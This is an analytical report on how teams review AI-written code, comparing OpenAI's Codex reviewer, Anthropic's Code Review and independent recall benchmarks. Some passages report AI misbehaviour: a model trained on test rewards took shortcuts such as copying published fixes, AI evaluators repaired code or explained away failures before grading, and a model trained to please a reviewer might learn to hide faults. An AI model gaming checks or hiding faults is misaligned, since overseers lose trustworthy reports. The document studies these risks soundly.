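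A change may also sit unreviewed when nobody clearly owns it. ETN's *Tekoäly kirjoittaa koodia nopeammin kuin ihminen ehtii tarkastaa* covers data on 2.7 million PRs from LinearB, a company that measures developer productivity, in which agent PRs waited more than five times as long for review as other PRs. ETN names missing ownership as a central problem. On public GitHub, however, Agarwal and colleagues found that agent PRs were merged several times faster than human ones. Ownership could explain the difference, because in a public repository the developer who prompted the agent often merges its work.

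Some open-source projects have made responsibility for AI-written code explicit. Rahman and colleagues cite a study by Hora and Robbes that found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub repositories, and 74% of those policies required human involvement.

Harjot Gill, CodeRabbit's chief executive, told Kerner that the company tracks the defects each engineer introduces. If an engineer ships risky changes without asking for a review, a human has to review their changes until their record improves. Few companies could copy this at present. Only 22% of LeadDev's respondents said their organisations track defects that reach production, while 30% said they track how much AI processing they use.

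### Limiting the inflow

If people have to answer for code, a team could accept only as much as its members can understand. Armin Ronacher, who created the web framework Flask, makes this case in *The Final Bottleneck* (2026). He compares pull requests (PRs) to any other queue. When work arrives faster than people can handle it, the backlog keeps growing until they slow the arrivals or turn some away. OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent project, had more than 2,500 open PRs when he wrote. Many PRs in such a queue go out of date before anyone reaches them, so letting every PR into the queue doesn't get them all merged. Another project, Pi, automatically closes PRs from people its maintainers don't already trust.

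Ronacher is not sure that limits will hold. He considers whether programmers will have to give in to the new pace, and says he doesn't know how that would work. But he believes machines cannot carry responsibility, so the people who do will remain the bottleneck.

If a team limited agent-written code to what people can read unaided, it would give up much of the speed it adopted agents to get. Bronsdon (2026), in *My Robot Army*, tells developers to stop reading code except in critical systems, because reading it slows their agents down. He has agents gather evidence that the code works and another model check that evidence. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, still values human review but has coding agents sort his queue of incoming pull requests. If sorting lets one person handle more pull requests, a limit based on unaided reading would be too strict.

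This objection is stronger inside a company, where one employer pays for both writing and reviewing and may accept some faults in return for speed. In a volunteer project, the contributor saves time but the maintainer has to do the review, so turning PRs away is a reasonable defence. Closing PRs based on trust in the contributor will still exclude some newcomers who do good work. Cate (2026), in *Attempting to reverse engineer code review*, explores a gate based on the PR itself, which must pass automatic checks before a person is asked to review it.

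### Reviewing intent instead of lines

Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, argues that people should stop trying to read every line and concentrate on intent and architecture. In its example, an agent writes 500 lines in five seconds, and an engineer needs thirty minutes to review them thoroughly. That is 1,000 lines an hour, at least twice the limit from the Cisco study, so a thorough review would probably take longer.

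Under this proposal, people would do more of their work before the agent writes anything. They would agree on what the software should do, then turn that into tests and constraints that automatically reject wrong code. Senior and junior engineers would work together with the agent, and the team would occasionally read parts of the codebase to understand them rather than to find bugs. In *Agents Write My Code. Agents Review It. I Referee*, Danjou divides the work similarly. He has agents look for bugs and thinks people will always be needed for knowledge that a company never wrote down.

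People learn how a program works partly by reading it. Agarwal and colleagues use the term "comprehension debt" for the understanding that a team fails to build. Their theory predicts that this debt will grow when reviewers focus on high-level intent, even if they review attentively. Someone who has not read the code for a year may approve a design that the code no longer follows. Thoughtworks acknowledges the risk of producing developers who can prompt an agent but cannot evaluate a system's design. Its remedies are sensible, but it gives no evidence that occasional group reading would be enough.

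Anthropic's Claude Code team appears less worried. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), Claude writes roughly 90% of the team's code, and the team says nobody keeps a complete mental model of it. Probably nobody had a complete mental model of most large programs before coding agents either, but someone had usually understood each part well enough to write it.

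### Saving people for risky changes

Gill would instead have people read some changes closely and leave the rest to machines. He told Kerner that he would sort changes by how they could fail and how far the damage could spread, regardless of who wrote them. Changes to payments, access permissions, database structure or interfaces that other programs rely on would go to an engineer who owns that area. Most of CodeRabbit's own low-risk changes go out without human review. Gill has a commercial interest in this arrangement, but 15% of the 171 usable proposals for team rules that Rahman and colleagues received also asked for risky AI-written changes to go to a suitable expert or decision-maker.

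Someone still has to identify the risky changes before reading them closely, and most of LeadDev's respondents said reviewers cannot do this consistently. JetBrains' *Our Framework for Reviewing AI-Generated Code* (2026), based on work with 17 practitioners and a survey of 43 more, explains why agents make this harder. When reviewing a familiar colleague's code, a reviewer has some idea which parts the colleague finds difficult and can ask about anything odd. An AI model presents every line with the same apparent confidence, even where its uncertainty was highest.

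Sorting changes by the part of the program they touch avoids some of this difficulty. It would have sent the shop's discount function to a person, for instance, because the function affects prices. But it could easily have missed the wrong number in Bun's table of file names, which was part of a translation meant to preserve the program's behaviour. The reviewers Rahman and colleagues surveyed seem wary of such cases, since the gap between their trust in human and AI code was widest for refactoring. A refactoring is low-risk only if it leaves the program's behaviour unchanged, and when the tests don't show whether it does, somebody has to read the code.

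## OpenAI's AI reviewer and the choice of which faults to report

An AI reviewer can read every line of every change, but a person usually has to deal with its reports. It has to report enough to keep faults from getting through, without raising so many doubtful points that people stop reading them. OpenAI faced this trade-off when it built a reviewer into Codex, its coding agent. When Trębacz and colleagues described the system in December 2025, it was reviewing every pull request at OpenAI and more than 100,000 a day from outside the company.

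### CriticGPT

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes the reviewer's predecessor, CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to criticise short pieces of code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each one. They then compared several critiques of the altered code. Because they knew where the bugs were, they could easily tell which critiques had found them, and OpenAI used their ratings to train the model.

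CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code unaided. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. The people inserting the bugs had instructions to pick ones that an AI critic sometimes missed, so the choice of bugs didn't favour the AI. But the contractors were reading unfamiliar code and sometimes didn't know the libraries it used, so a developer who knew the codebase might have done much better.

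CriticGPT also reported more imaginary bugs than people did. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims caught more real bugs but also included more false claims. They could adjust this balance by generating 28 candidate critiques and selecting one using a score that gave extra credit for each problem raised. Increasing the credit made the critiques more thorough but less reliable, and the researchers did not know which setting would help the reader most. When contractors edited CriticGPT's critiques instead of writing their own from scratch, they caught about as many bugs as the model alone, with fewer false claims.

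CriticGPT could not open other files or run anything, which made it unusable for most real code changes. Trębacz, who worked on both systems, and her colleagues write that CriticGPT was not suitable for deployment.

### How the Codex reviewer examines a change

Codex can review a PR automatically when it is ready, or when somebody asks in a comment. It reads the diff and compares it with the PR's description, according to OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025). This comparison can reveal a change that works but does something other than what its author described. It would not have caught the shop's discount function, which matched the request.

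Next, the reviewer searches the rest of the repository for code that the change might affect. Srikanth (2026), in *Custom Code Review rules for Codex*, gives an example in which a one-line cleanup renames an internal message from "rawResponseItem/completed" to "rawResponseItem/done". The new code compiles, and nothing in the diff looks wrong. But Codex Cloud, the hosted version of the agent, listens for the old name and would stop receiving the message. A reviewer cannot learn this from the diff alone, but might find the code that depends on the old name by searching the repository, if that code is there.

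The reviewer can also run code and tests to check a possible fault. For example, if a function might fail when a shopping basket is empty, the reviewer can call it with an empty basket. If the function crashes, the reviewer can report an observation instead of a guess, and if nothing goes wrong, it can drop the point before a person spends time on it. Running code helps with both recall and precision, although the reviewer often lacks the full set-up in which the software will run.

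Finally, the reviewer decides what to report. OpenAI's *Codex code review in GitHub* says that Codex posts only P0 and P1 problems, the two most severe categories. For teams building their own version, OpenAI's *Build Code Review with the Codex SDK* supplies a prompt that asks for problems that the pull request introduced and that its author can act on. Each finding comes with the affected lines, a priority from 0 to 3 and a confidence score from 0 to 1.

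To test the design, OpenAI had experienced engineers rate AI review comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. Given only the diff, GPT-5 found many important problems but also raised many false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues found that it caught more critical problems with fewer false alarms when it could access the repository and run code, and that training it specifically for review improved results further. Because they added repository access and code execution together, the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

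The ratings are also uncertain. In a talk on the system, Trębacz said that even very experienced engineers struggle to judge a comment on code they don't maintain. Even with her own code, she more than once thought that Codex was wrong and discovered only after an hour of investigation that it was right. Raters in OpenAI's tests may therefore have marked some correct comments as incorrect, and accepted some wrong comments because they were plausible.

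### When a finding is worth reporting

Trębacz and colleagues give a formula for the expected value of reporting a finding:

```
P(correct) × C_saved − C_human verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm
```

P(correct) is the probability that the finding is a real fault, and P(incorrect) is the probability that it isn't. C_saved is the loss that the team avoids by learning of a real fault now. C_human verification is the effort of having a person check the finding, whether or not the finding is right. C_false alarm is the further damage if the finding is wrong, such as a needless change to working code or a developer taking the next comment less seriously. A finding is worth reporting if the total is above zero.

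For example, suppose that catching a real fault saves 120 minutes, checking a finding takes 10, and a false alarm wastes another 20. If p is the probability that the finding is correct, reporting it saves an average of 120p − 10 − 20(1 − p) minutes, or 140p − 30. This is positive when p is above 30/140, or about 21%, so the reviewer should report some findings that are probably wrong. If the fault is minor and catching it saves only 15 minutes, the average is 35p − 30, and p must be above about 86%.

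Some faults are not worth reporting even when the reviewer is certain they are real. If ignoring a fault would lose five minutes and checking it would take ten, telling the author about it wastes time. Trębacz and colleagues give the example of a typo in a comment in a personal research notebook.

The thresholds depend heavily on how long checking takes. If every finding took an hour to check, as some of Trębacz's did, the threshold for the 120-minute fault would rise from 21% to 57%, and the 15-minute fault would never be worth reporting. The reviewer therefore has good reason to run the code first and show the author what happened, since more findings are worth reporting when the evidence makes them quicker to check.

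The formula describes what OpenAI wants from the reviewer, but Trębacz and colleagues put no numbers on the costs, and they call their balance between precision and recall "an opinionated guess". The formula also works less well for very serious faults. If a security hole would take up 100 hours, the threshold falls to about 0.5%, and a reviewer that followed the formula would report even suspicions that were wrong 199 times in 200. Developers would soon stop reading its reports. The cost of a false alarm depends on how many others there have been, so a team can't set it separately for each finding.

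### What a clean review means

A reviewer that follows this formula will sometimes leave real faults unreported. Suppose it finds ten possible faults in a change, each with a 60% chance of being a real 15-minute fault. On average six are real, but none reaches the 86% threshold, so the reviewer reports nothing and the author sees a clean review. This is still the right decision for the author's time, because investigating all ten would lose them a net 90 minutes.

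A clean review means only that the reviewer found nothing that met its standard for reporting. In her talk, Trębacz said that some people had already begun to treat the reviewer's approval as a sign that code was safe to release. The formula does not account for this risk, because it covers the findings that the reviewer reports and not what people conclude when it reports none.

The right threshold for reporting a fault also depends on how closely people will review the code. A colleague who reads a change closely may catch a fault that the AI reviewer leaves out. At the company that doubled its output, a third of PRs eventually had no human review, so an unreported fault in one of those would have been more likely to reach customers. Catching it would have been more valuable, so the AI reviewer should have needed less certainty to report it than it would for a PR that a colleague was going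 to read closely.

A test at Datadog, which makes software for monitoring other software, gives some idea of how many faults AI review misses. OpenAI's *Datadog uses Codex for system-level code review* (2026) describes how Datadog had Codex review old pull requests that had contributed to production incidents, as if they were new. Datadog then asked the engineers responsible for each incident whether Codex's comments would have made a difference. They said yes for more than ten incidents, roughly 22% of those examined. For the others, nobody confirmed that the review would have helped.

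These were difficult cases, since every pull request had already passed a review, and Codex did better than any other tool Datadog tried. Catching a fifth of the faults that people had missed could be very valuable. But the engineers knew what had gone wrong when they judged the comments, which probably made vague warnings seem more useful than they would have been at the time. The account comes from OpenAI's marketing and omits how many false alarms Codex raised.

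### Writing down what the team cares about

Teams can change what the reviewer reports by putting rules in a file called AGENTS.md, which Codex reads before it reviews. In a test of such rules that Srikanth described in July 2026, Codex reported 98% of the known violations in a set of changes, compared with 58.3% in the baseline. In the example of the renamed message, the team had named this group of messages in a rule and instructed reviewers to protect them, so Codex didn't have to discover the dependency itself.

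OpenAI designed the test, and Srikanth gives no figure for false alarms, although he says that broad instructions could easily create noise. The result still suggests that stating the design intent helps, because Codex missed about two-fifths of the problems when nobody had told it what the team wanted and almost none when somebody had. A rule of this kind is a small specification. If the shop had had a rule that discounts apply only to the part of an order above the threshold, Codex could have flagged the function. But somebody would have had to think of that rule before the mistake happened, and the owner didn't know that her request was ambiguous.

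### What authors did with the comments

Codex comments on 36% of the PRs it wrote entirely by itself in the cloud. According to Trębacz and colleagues, authors change the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written PRs.

These figures do not measure the reviewer's precision, which could be higher or lower than 46%. An author may change the code because that is the easiest way to deal with a comment, especially since they can ask Codex to make the change, and some of those changes fix nothing. Other comments describe real faults that the author tolerates, postpones or wrongly dismisses. An author less patient than Trębacz would have ignored the comments that took her an hour to understand, and OpenAI would have counted those comments as leading to no change.

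The gap between 46% and 53% is also hard to interpret. The reviewer may raise more false alarms on Codex's code, or people may take less care with code they didn't write. The two groups of PRs probably contain different kinds of work as well. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge this last problem but take the similar rates as a sign that the reviewer works about as well on Codex's code as on people's.

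That conclusion goes further than the figures allow. The same underlying model writes and reviews the code, so it may miss the kinds of mistakes it tends to make. Missed mistakes produce no comments, so they can't lower the share of comments that lead to a change. They might lower the share of PRs that receive comments, but Trębacz and colleagues give no figure for human-written PRs to compare with the 36%. Independent tests of AI reviewers are better evidence than OpenAI's records on whether a model misses the mistakes it tends to make.

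Two other results in the post are encouraging but weak. More than 80% of reactions to the comments were positive, though this counts only people who chose to react. OpenAI also saw fewer merged PRs that needed a later bug fix, but it gives no numbers. Srikanth writes that by July 2026, the number of PRs at OpenAI each week had more than doubled since the fourth quarter. If Codex still commented at the same rate per PR, developers had more than twice as many comments to check.

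### Whether checking is cheaper than writing

AI review can keep up with AI-written code only if checking code takes less work than writing it. Trębacz and colleagues argue that it does. An agent may have to explore many approaches to write a correct change, but a reviewer needs only one failing case to show that a change is wrong. This is plausible for finding a fault, but showing that a change has no faults is much harder, because the reviewer would have to rule out failure in every case.

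To test the claim, OpenAI collected problems in its own codebase that an earlier AI reviewer had reported and people had confirmed. It then had a newer model, GPT-5.1-Codex, review the same code changes with different computing budgets (limits on how much text the model could generate while thinking). The reviewer found a large share of the serious problems even when its budget was a small fraction of what had gone into writing the code. A larger budget mostly made its confidence more accurate and reduced false alarms.

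At every budget, the reviewer found a smaller share of the known problems in code written by Codex than in code written by people, and that share fell faster as the budget shrank. Low-budget reviews therefore worked least well on the code for which OpenAI most needed them. Trębacz and colleagues suggest that faults in the two kinds of code may differ in how hard they are to detect.

The test also covered only faults that an AI reviewer had already found. Imagine that the code contained 100 serious faults, the earlier reviewer found 40, and the newer one found 32 of those 40. The newer reviewer's recall in the test would be 80%, but if it found none of the other 60, its true recall would be 32%. It might well have found some of them, but they would not have counted because nobody had confirmed that they were faults. The test does show that finding a fault of a familiar kind again takes little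 computing.

The Qwen team, which develops Alibaba's AI models, takes the opposite view in *The Verification Horizon* (2026). It argues that agents can now generate complex code easily and that checking it reliably has become the harder problem, mainly because a check can only approximate what a person wants. People leave things out of their requests, and often don't realise what they have left out until they see a result they dislike.

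In one of several experiments where a check failed, the team trained a model on bug-fixing tasks and rewarded it for passing tests. The model learned to take shortcuts, such as looking up the fix that a project's developers had already published. Across three sets of test tasks, it passed 69% of tasks on average, solving 40% properly and passing 29% after taking a shortcut. The team then trained the model with a monitor that inspected its actions and penalised shortcuts. This time it passed only 61%, but almost all of those were proper solutions, so anyone comparing only the test results would have chosen the worse model.

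The experiment shows that passing the tests no longer measured the skill the team wanted to teach. It doesn't show that the tests accepted bad programs, because a published fix is working code. The monitor that guided the training also counted the shortcuts, so the model may have used others that the monitor didn't detect.

A second set of experiments is closer to code review. The Qwen team had AI evaluators grade whole programs against written descriptions of what each program should do. The early evaluators often read the code without running it and passed programs that looked right but weren't. Others tested individual functions and missed that the program as a whole was broken. Some repaired the code before grading it or explained away its failures.

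Better instructions raised the evaluator's success rate from 58% to 67% when it had to choose the best of up to four programs, as judged by the original project's tests. A still more detailed version brought the rate back down to 60%. The best model that the team tried, Claude Opus 4.7, chose correctly 70% of the time, and its wrong choices were usually not much worse than the best program. These results support OpenAI's decision to let its reviewer run code, and they also make it harder to believe that a reviewer can do the whole job cheaply.

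The two groups disagree less than it seems, because they mean different things by checking. OpenAI measured how much computing it takes to find a known bug, while the Qwen team asked whether a check captures what somebody wanted. With the discount function, confirming that the code matches the request takes seconds, but no amount of computing would reveal that the owner meant something else. The Qwen team also never directly compares the effort of checking code with that of writing it. Its claim that writing has become easy doesn't fit all of its results, since one of its smaller models scored only about 25 out of 100 at building whole programs, even after extra training.

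Other research suggests that the cost of checking depends on when it happens. In *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), agents worked through multi-step tasks, and checking some steps did nothing or made the result worse. Checking only the closing steps, 4% of all steps, allowed the agent to solve 76.6% of tasks at 1.29 times the usual cost. Checking so few steps kept the total cost down. If the checks account for all of the extra cost, each one cost about seven times as much as an ordinary step, partly because it involved generating alternative actions to compare. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026), which compares 17 ways of checking on seven coding models, also supports independent review as a good use of extra computing. It found only modest gains from giving the agent instructions or reminders.

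### Reviewers for training and reviewers for people

OpenAI also uses automatic checks to train Codex to write code, and Trębacz and colleagues argue that these checks need different settings from the reviewer that developers see. No person reads the findings during training, so a false alarm wastes nobody's time. The checks can also have extra information about the task, such as exactly what the code should do. A reviewer of real PRs usually has to guess what the code should do, and comments based on a wrong guess will annoy developers.

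Under the formula, the 15-minute fault is worth reporting at a probability of 86% if a person has to deal with the finding, but at about 6% if nobody has to verify it and a false alarm does the equivalent of one minute's damage. A check set to 6% would catch many more faults, but developers would probably turn it off within a week.

*The Verification Horizon* suggests that too many false alarms can also hurt training. In one common method, a model produces many solutions and is trained on the ones an evaluator rates highly. The evaluator can reject some good solutions when there are plenty, as long as it keeps out the bad ones, but when there are few, rejecting good ones leaves too little to learn from. In the paper's experiment, a model trained on about 9,100 highly rated programs scored 23.5, and one trained on the same number chosen at random scored 21.6. But a model trained longer on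 all 19,050 programs, good and bad, scored 24.8.

Reinforcement learning, in which the model gets a reward for each attempt, has even stricter requirements. The evaluator must consistently give better code a higher reward. If it finds something wrong with every attempt and scores them all low, it may be technically correct each time, but the model can't learn which attempts were better. OpenAI's view that over-sensitive checks are acceptable in training is therefore only partly right.

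Using the deployed reviewer to train Codex as well would create a further problem. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model trained to please a reviewer may pick up habits that frustrate developers, such as excessive caution. It might also learn to hide its faults. If OpenAI rewarded Codex for code that the deployed reviewer passed, Codex could learn to write code in which that reviewer finds nothing. The reviewer would then make fewer comments even if the code had not improved.

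## Anthropic's multi-agent reviewer, and independent tests of AI reviewers

Anthropic built Code Review, an AI reviewer, for its own engineers before offering it to customers in March 2026. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), the amount of code each of its engineers produced had tripled in a year, and customers said reviewers skimmed many of their PRs instead of reading them carefully. Code Review examines nearly every PR at Anthropic and divides the work among several agents. A person still decides whether to approve the change.

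### Searching, then filtering

When someone opens a pull request, the agents read the diff and the surrounding code in parallel, each looking for a different kind of fault. A verification step then checks each suspected fault against what the code does, according to Anthropic's product documentation, *Code Review*. The system discards suspicions that fail the check, merges duplicates, ranks the rest by severity and posts them as comments on the affected lines. Large changes get more agents than small ones.

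The searching agents can report faults they are unsure about, because the verification step can filter out most of the false alarms before a developer sees them. Suppose a change contains ten real faults, and the searchers report eight of them along with twelve false alarms, which gives a precision of 40% and a recall of 80%. If the verification step discards ten of the false alarms and, by mistake, one real fault, the developer sees seven real faults and two false alarms. Precision rises to 78%, but recall falls to 70%. Filtering cannot raise recall, because it cannot add faults that the searchers missed.

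In one case at Anthropic, the reviewer flagged a one-line change that would have broken authentication for a live service. The engineer later said they would not have caught the problem. The reviewer also reports existing bugs in code near a change. In TrueNAS, an open-source storage system, it found code that silently wiped a store of encryption keys on every sync.

### What Anthropic's figures leave out

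The share of Anthropic's PRs that receive substantive review comments has risen from 16% before it adopted Code Review to 54% now. Anthropic doesn't say whether the 54% includes the AI reviewer's own comments, but it probably does, since Anthropic credits the tool with the rise. If so, the rise doesn't show that people are reading more of the code. At the company that doubled its output, the share of PRs with a written human comment fell while AI review spread.

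Code Review reports problems in 84% of PRs with more than 1,000 changed lines and in 31% of those with fewer than 50. It averages 7.5 findings per large PR and 0.5 per small one. It therefore reports fewer problems per line in large PRs, with under 7.5 findings per thousand changed lines, compared with over 10 in small PRs. Large PRs may contain more routine code, or Code Review may miss a larger share of their faults.

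Anthropic also reports that engineers marked fewer than 1% of findings as incorrect. The reviewer's precision could still be below 99%, because engineers may have ignored or never read many of the findings they left unmarked. For example, if they judged only 50 of 1,000 findings and marked eight as incorrect, they would have marked 0.8% of all findings but 16% of those they judged.

Anthropic doesn't say how many findings its engineers judged or how they recorded their verdicts. In the customer version, each comment has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, but a busy developer may ignore a false alarm without clicking either. The low figure suggests that false alarms rarely annoyed people enough to make them complain. To estimate precision, though, someone would have to check whether each finding in a sample was correct.

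The most important omission from Anthropic's published figures is an estimate of recall, the share of real faults that the reviewer catches. The figures are consistent with a reviewer that catches most serious faults or only a minority of them.

A review takes about 20 minutes on average and costs $15 to $25. At the company that doubled its output, the average developer opened 44.3 PRs in April 2026. One review of each PR at these prices would cost roughly $660 to $1,110 per developer a month, about as much as the $856 the company already spent on Claude Code. Its PRs were mostly small, so the cost might be lower, but a team that has every new version of a PR reviewed would pay for several reviews per PR.

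The documentation, which covers changes up to July 2026, gives the same time and price and adds no accuracy figures. Anthropic also offers a deeper review that developers start themselves, which typically costs $5 to $25. Anthropic says this system independently reproduces every finding before reporting it, which is better evidence than a lack of complaints, but it gives no recall figure for this version either. By default, the deeper review does not accept changes of more than 8,000 lines, so someone would have had to split up the largest changes in the Bun port before it could review them.

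### What developers do with AI comments

Public repositories provide evidence that doesn't depend on a vendor's own account. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) examined 278,790 review conversations from 300 GitHub projects between 2022 and November 2025. Each began with a comment on a particular block of changed code. AI agents started 56% of them and people the rest.

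More than 95% of the agents' comments pointed out defects or suggested improvements to the code. People made many such comments too, but 31% of their comments on human-written code were attempts to understand it, such as asking why a change removed something. Agents seldom asked such questions. Answering one may lead an author to discover that the code doesn't do what they intended.

Developers adopted 16.6% of the specific code changes that agents suggested, compared with 56.5% of those that people suggested. But agents made more than three times as many suggestions, so developers adopted almost the same number from each, about 14,600 of 88,011 from agents and about 14,500 of 25,673 from people. Developers therefore had to sort through far more suggestions to find the useful ones from agents.

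Zhong and colleagues counted a suggestion as adopted only if the developer changed the same line and the new code resembled the suggestion more than the old code. A developer who agreed there was a fault but fixed it differently would count as not adopting the suggestion, so these adoption rates do not measure precision. People still did better on a broader measure that also counted other changes that addressed a comment. When people reviewed human-written code, 47.6% of conversations led to a related change, compared with 24.5% when an agent started the review. The 24.5% figure is well below the rate of about half that OpenAI reports for its own reviewer.

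In a sample of Claude Code's reviews, 22.5% of conversations led to a change, compared with 31.2% for agents overall. But the data end before Anthropic launched Code Review, so they come from an earlier tool.

In *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) followed 1.02 million reviewed PRs in 207 projects as the projects moved from human review to simple language-model reviewers and then to agents. In projects that adopted AI reviewers gradually, review time fell from 8.5 to 6.0 days per thousand changed lines by the time they were using agents. In those that switched to agents rapidly, it fell from 10.4 to 5.9. The remaining 22% of projects, which had relied heavily on the earlier language-model reviewers, saw no significant change.

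These gains are hard to interpret because the measure divides decision time by the size of the change. If a team takes two days to decide on a PR, that counts as four days per thousand lines for a 500-line PR but only two for a 1,000-line PR. In the projects where review became faster, reviews involving agents tended to cover larger changes, which could account for part of the improvement. Some of the improvement is probably real, because reviews that agents started in these projects were also less likely to last more than two days.

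The study found no matching improvement in review quality, which it measured by counting warning signs such as very large changes and missing descriptions. At least one warning sign appeared in 69% to 76% of human-only reviews, depending on the type of project and the period, and in 78% to 94% of reviews involving AI. The difference came mainly from a rule that flags a PR when one reviewer handles at least half of its author's PRs. A project that uses the same AI reviewer for every PR will trigger this rule however good the reviews are, so the higher rate doesn't show that AI reviewers miss more faults.

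The conversations give more cause for concern. In most reviews that agents started, the agent summarised the change and a person replied with one short comment. One person wrote, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me," and the project merged the PR.

### Recall on known faults

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces CRBugBench, the most informative recent test of recall. It contains 1,000 PRs from 98 open-source projects, each with a bug that people confirmed and fixed. In half of the PRs, a human reviewer spotted the bug before the merge. In the rest, somebody reported and fixed the bug later, and the researchers traced it back to the PR that introduced it.

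Each AI reviewer received the code as it stood at the time, without any later history, and had restricted internet access. It then listed its findings in order of severity. Three AI models voted on whether any of the top five findings matched the known bug. When the researchers checked 40 reviews themselves, they agreed with the vote almost every time.

The best reviewer, Claude Opus 5, found 71.9% of the bugs. It found 79.6% of those that people had caught before merging and 64.2% of those that had been merged. The 64.2% figure better indicates what an AI reviewer might add, because whatever review the project did had already missed those bugs. A review cost about $3 and took about ten minutes.

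Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, found only 47.7% of the bugs, so recall appears to have risen quickly. But newer models also report more issues. The table below averages the results for the two kinds of bug.

| Model | Bug is the top finding | Bug is in the top five | Average number of findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36% | 48% | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37% | 57% | 3.1 |
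| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 58% | 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 42% | 72% | 6.3 |

For a developer who reads only the top finding, the gain from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5 is about six percentage points, not 24, because most of the improvement comes from a longer list of findings. The extra findings could be real faults that nobody had recorded, or false alarms. Yang and colleagues measured only recall, so their results cannot show how much time developers would waste on false alarms.

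They also estimate that people and Opus 5 together would catch 82.1% of the bugs, compared with 50% for people alone. The 50% doesn't measure how well people review code, because the benchmark was built with equal numbers of bugs that human reviewers had caught and missed. The 82.1% is the average of 100% for the bugs that people caught and 64.2% for the bugs that people missed. The 64.2% shows that AI reviewers can find many bugs that people miss.

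On 800 further tasks from two large private company repositories, performance fell by up to 25.5%. Only 23% of the bugs there were visible in the diff, compared with 46% in the open-source projects, which accounts for about a fifth of the drop in performance. The models may also have seen some of the open-source code and its later fixes during training, but they could not have seen the private code.

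The larger models opened the file containing the bug in 95.6% of reviews but correctly identified the bug in only 56.2%, so most of their failures came after they had opened the right file. All the models spent most of their time reading and searching, and only 8% of their steps involved running code. They also did worse on large changes, so Anthropic's lower rate of findings per line on large PRs may be partly due to missed bugs.

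Most of the researchers work at Microsoft, which sells Copilot, the tool they used to run the models. That gives them less reason to favour Anthropic's models, which performed best, but more reason to present AI review as useful.

Other benchmarks give lower figures. Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested reviewers on the 584 known defects in *CR-Bench-v2*. The strongest found about a third of them, and Google's Gemini Code Assist found 8.1%. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) reports that tools including Claude Code and Codex caught about 40% of the problems human reviewers had raised. The three benchmarks use different defects, models and scoring rules, so there is no single recall figure for AI review. None of them tested Anthropic's Code Review service.

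In Yang and colleagues' experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, other ways of using several agents raised recall by 2.8 percentage points on average, at 3.7 times the cost. Asking one agent for a more comprehensive list raised it by 5.3 points with little change in cost. This is some reason to doubt that extra searching agents justify Anthropic's price. But the comparison leaves out false alarms, and removing those is a large part of what Anthropic's extra agents do.

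### Shared blind spots

Code Review raises a further problem at companies that also use Claude to write their code. InfoQ's *Anthropic Introduces Agent-Based Code Review for Claude Code* quotes a user who objected that having Claude review its own work fell short of a minimum safety standard. According to the LeadDev survey, this arrangement is common. Zhong and colleagues' GitHub data included 928 conversations in which an agent reviewed agent-written code, and in 94% of them the same agent wrote and reviewed the code.

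Suppose a change contains 100 faults, and each of two reviewers misses 20 of them. If their misses are independent, the second reviewer also misses 20% of the 20 faults that got past the first. Only four faults, or 4%, escape both. But if both reviewers miss exactly the same faults, all 20 escape, and the second review adds nothing. The general rule is:

```
share missed by both = share A misses × share of A's misses that B also misses
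```

If reviewers A and B each catch 80% of bugs, the share they both miss depends on how much their misses overlap. It is 4% (20% × 20%) if their misses are independent, 10% if B overlooks half of what A missed, and 20% if they miss the same bugs. Testing each reviewer separately would not reveal the difference, because each one's recall is 80% in all three cases.

Experiments so far give only limited support for having a different company's model review the code. This is meant to address the risk that two copies of the same model might miss the same things because they were trained on the same data.

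Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, had Claude Opus 4.6 write 30 texts (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) and plant five errors in each. Two reviews by fresh copies of Claude found 64 of the 150 errors between them. One review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 85. But GPT-5.4 found 64 by itself, as many as both Claude reviews together, so the mixed pair may have done better simply because GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer. In a comparison on 145 errors, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance.

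Song's data also show that different models can miss the same errors more often than chance would predict. Claude missed 94 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 missed 86. If their misses had been independent, they would have had about 54 in common (94 × 86 ÷ 150), but they had 65. Some errors are probably hard for any model to detect.

The experiment has other weaknesses. Only ten of the 30 pieces were code. On those, Claude scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4 on a measure that combines precision and recall. Song used an automatic matcher, which relied partly on shared keywords, to determine which errors a review had found, and did not check the results by hand.

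*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested code review on 116 programming-contest problems. One model wrote a program, and a reviewer read it and produced a final version without running anything. The table shows how many programs passed the tests before and after review, how many the reviewer fixed, and how many it broke.

| Writer | Reviewer | Passed before | Passed after | Fixed | Broken |
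|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.5) | Claude Opus 4.7 | 83 | 104 | 26 | 5 |
| Codex (GPT-5.5) | Codex (GPT-5.5) | 83 | 98 | 21 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 106 | 106 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Codex (GPT-5.5) | 106 | 96 | 3 | 13 |

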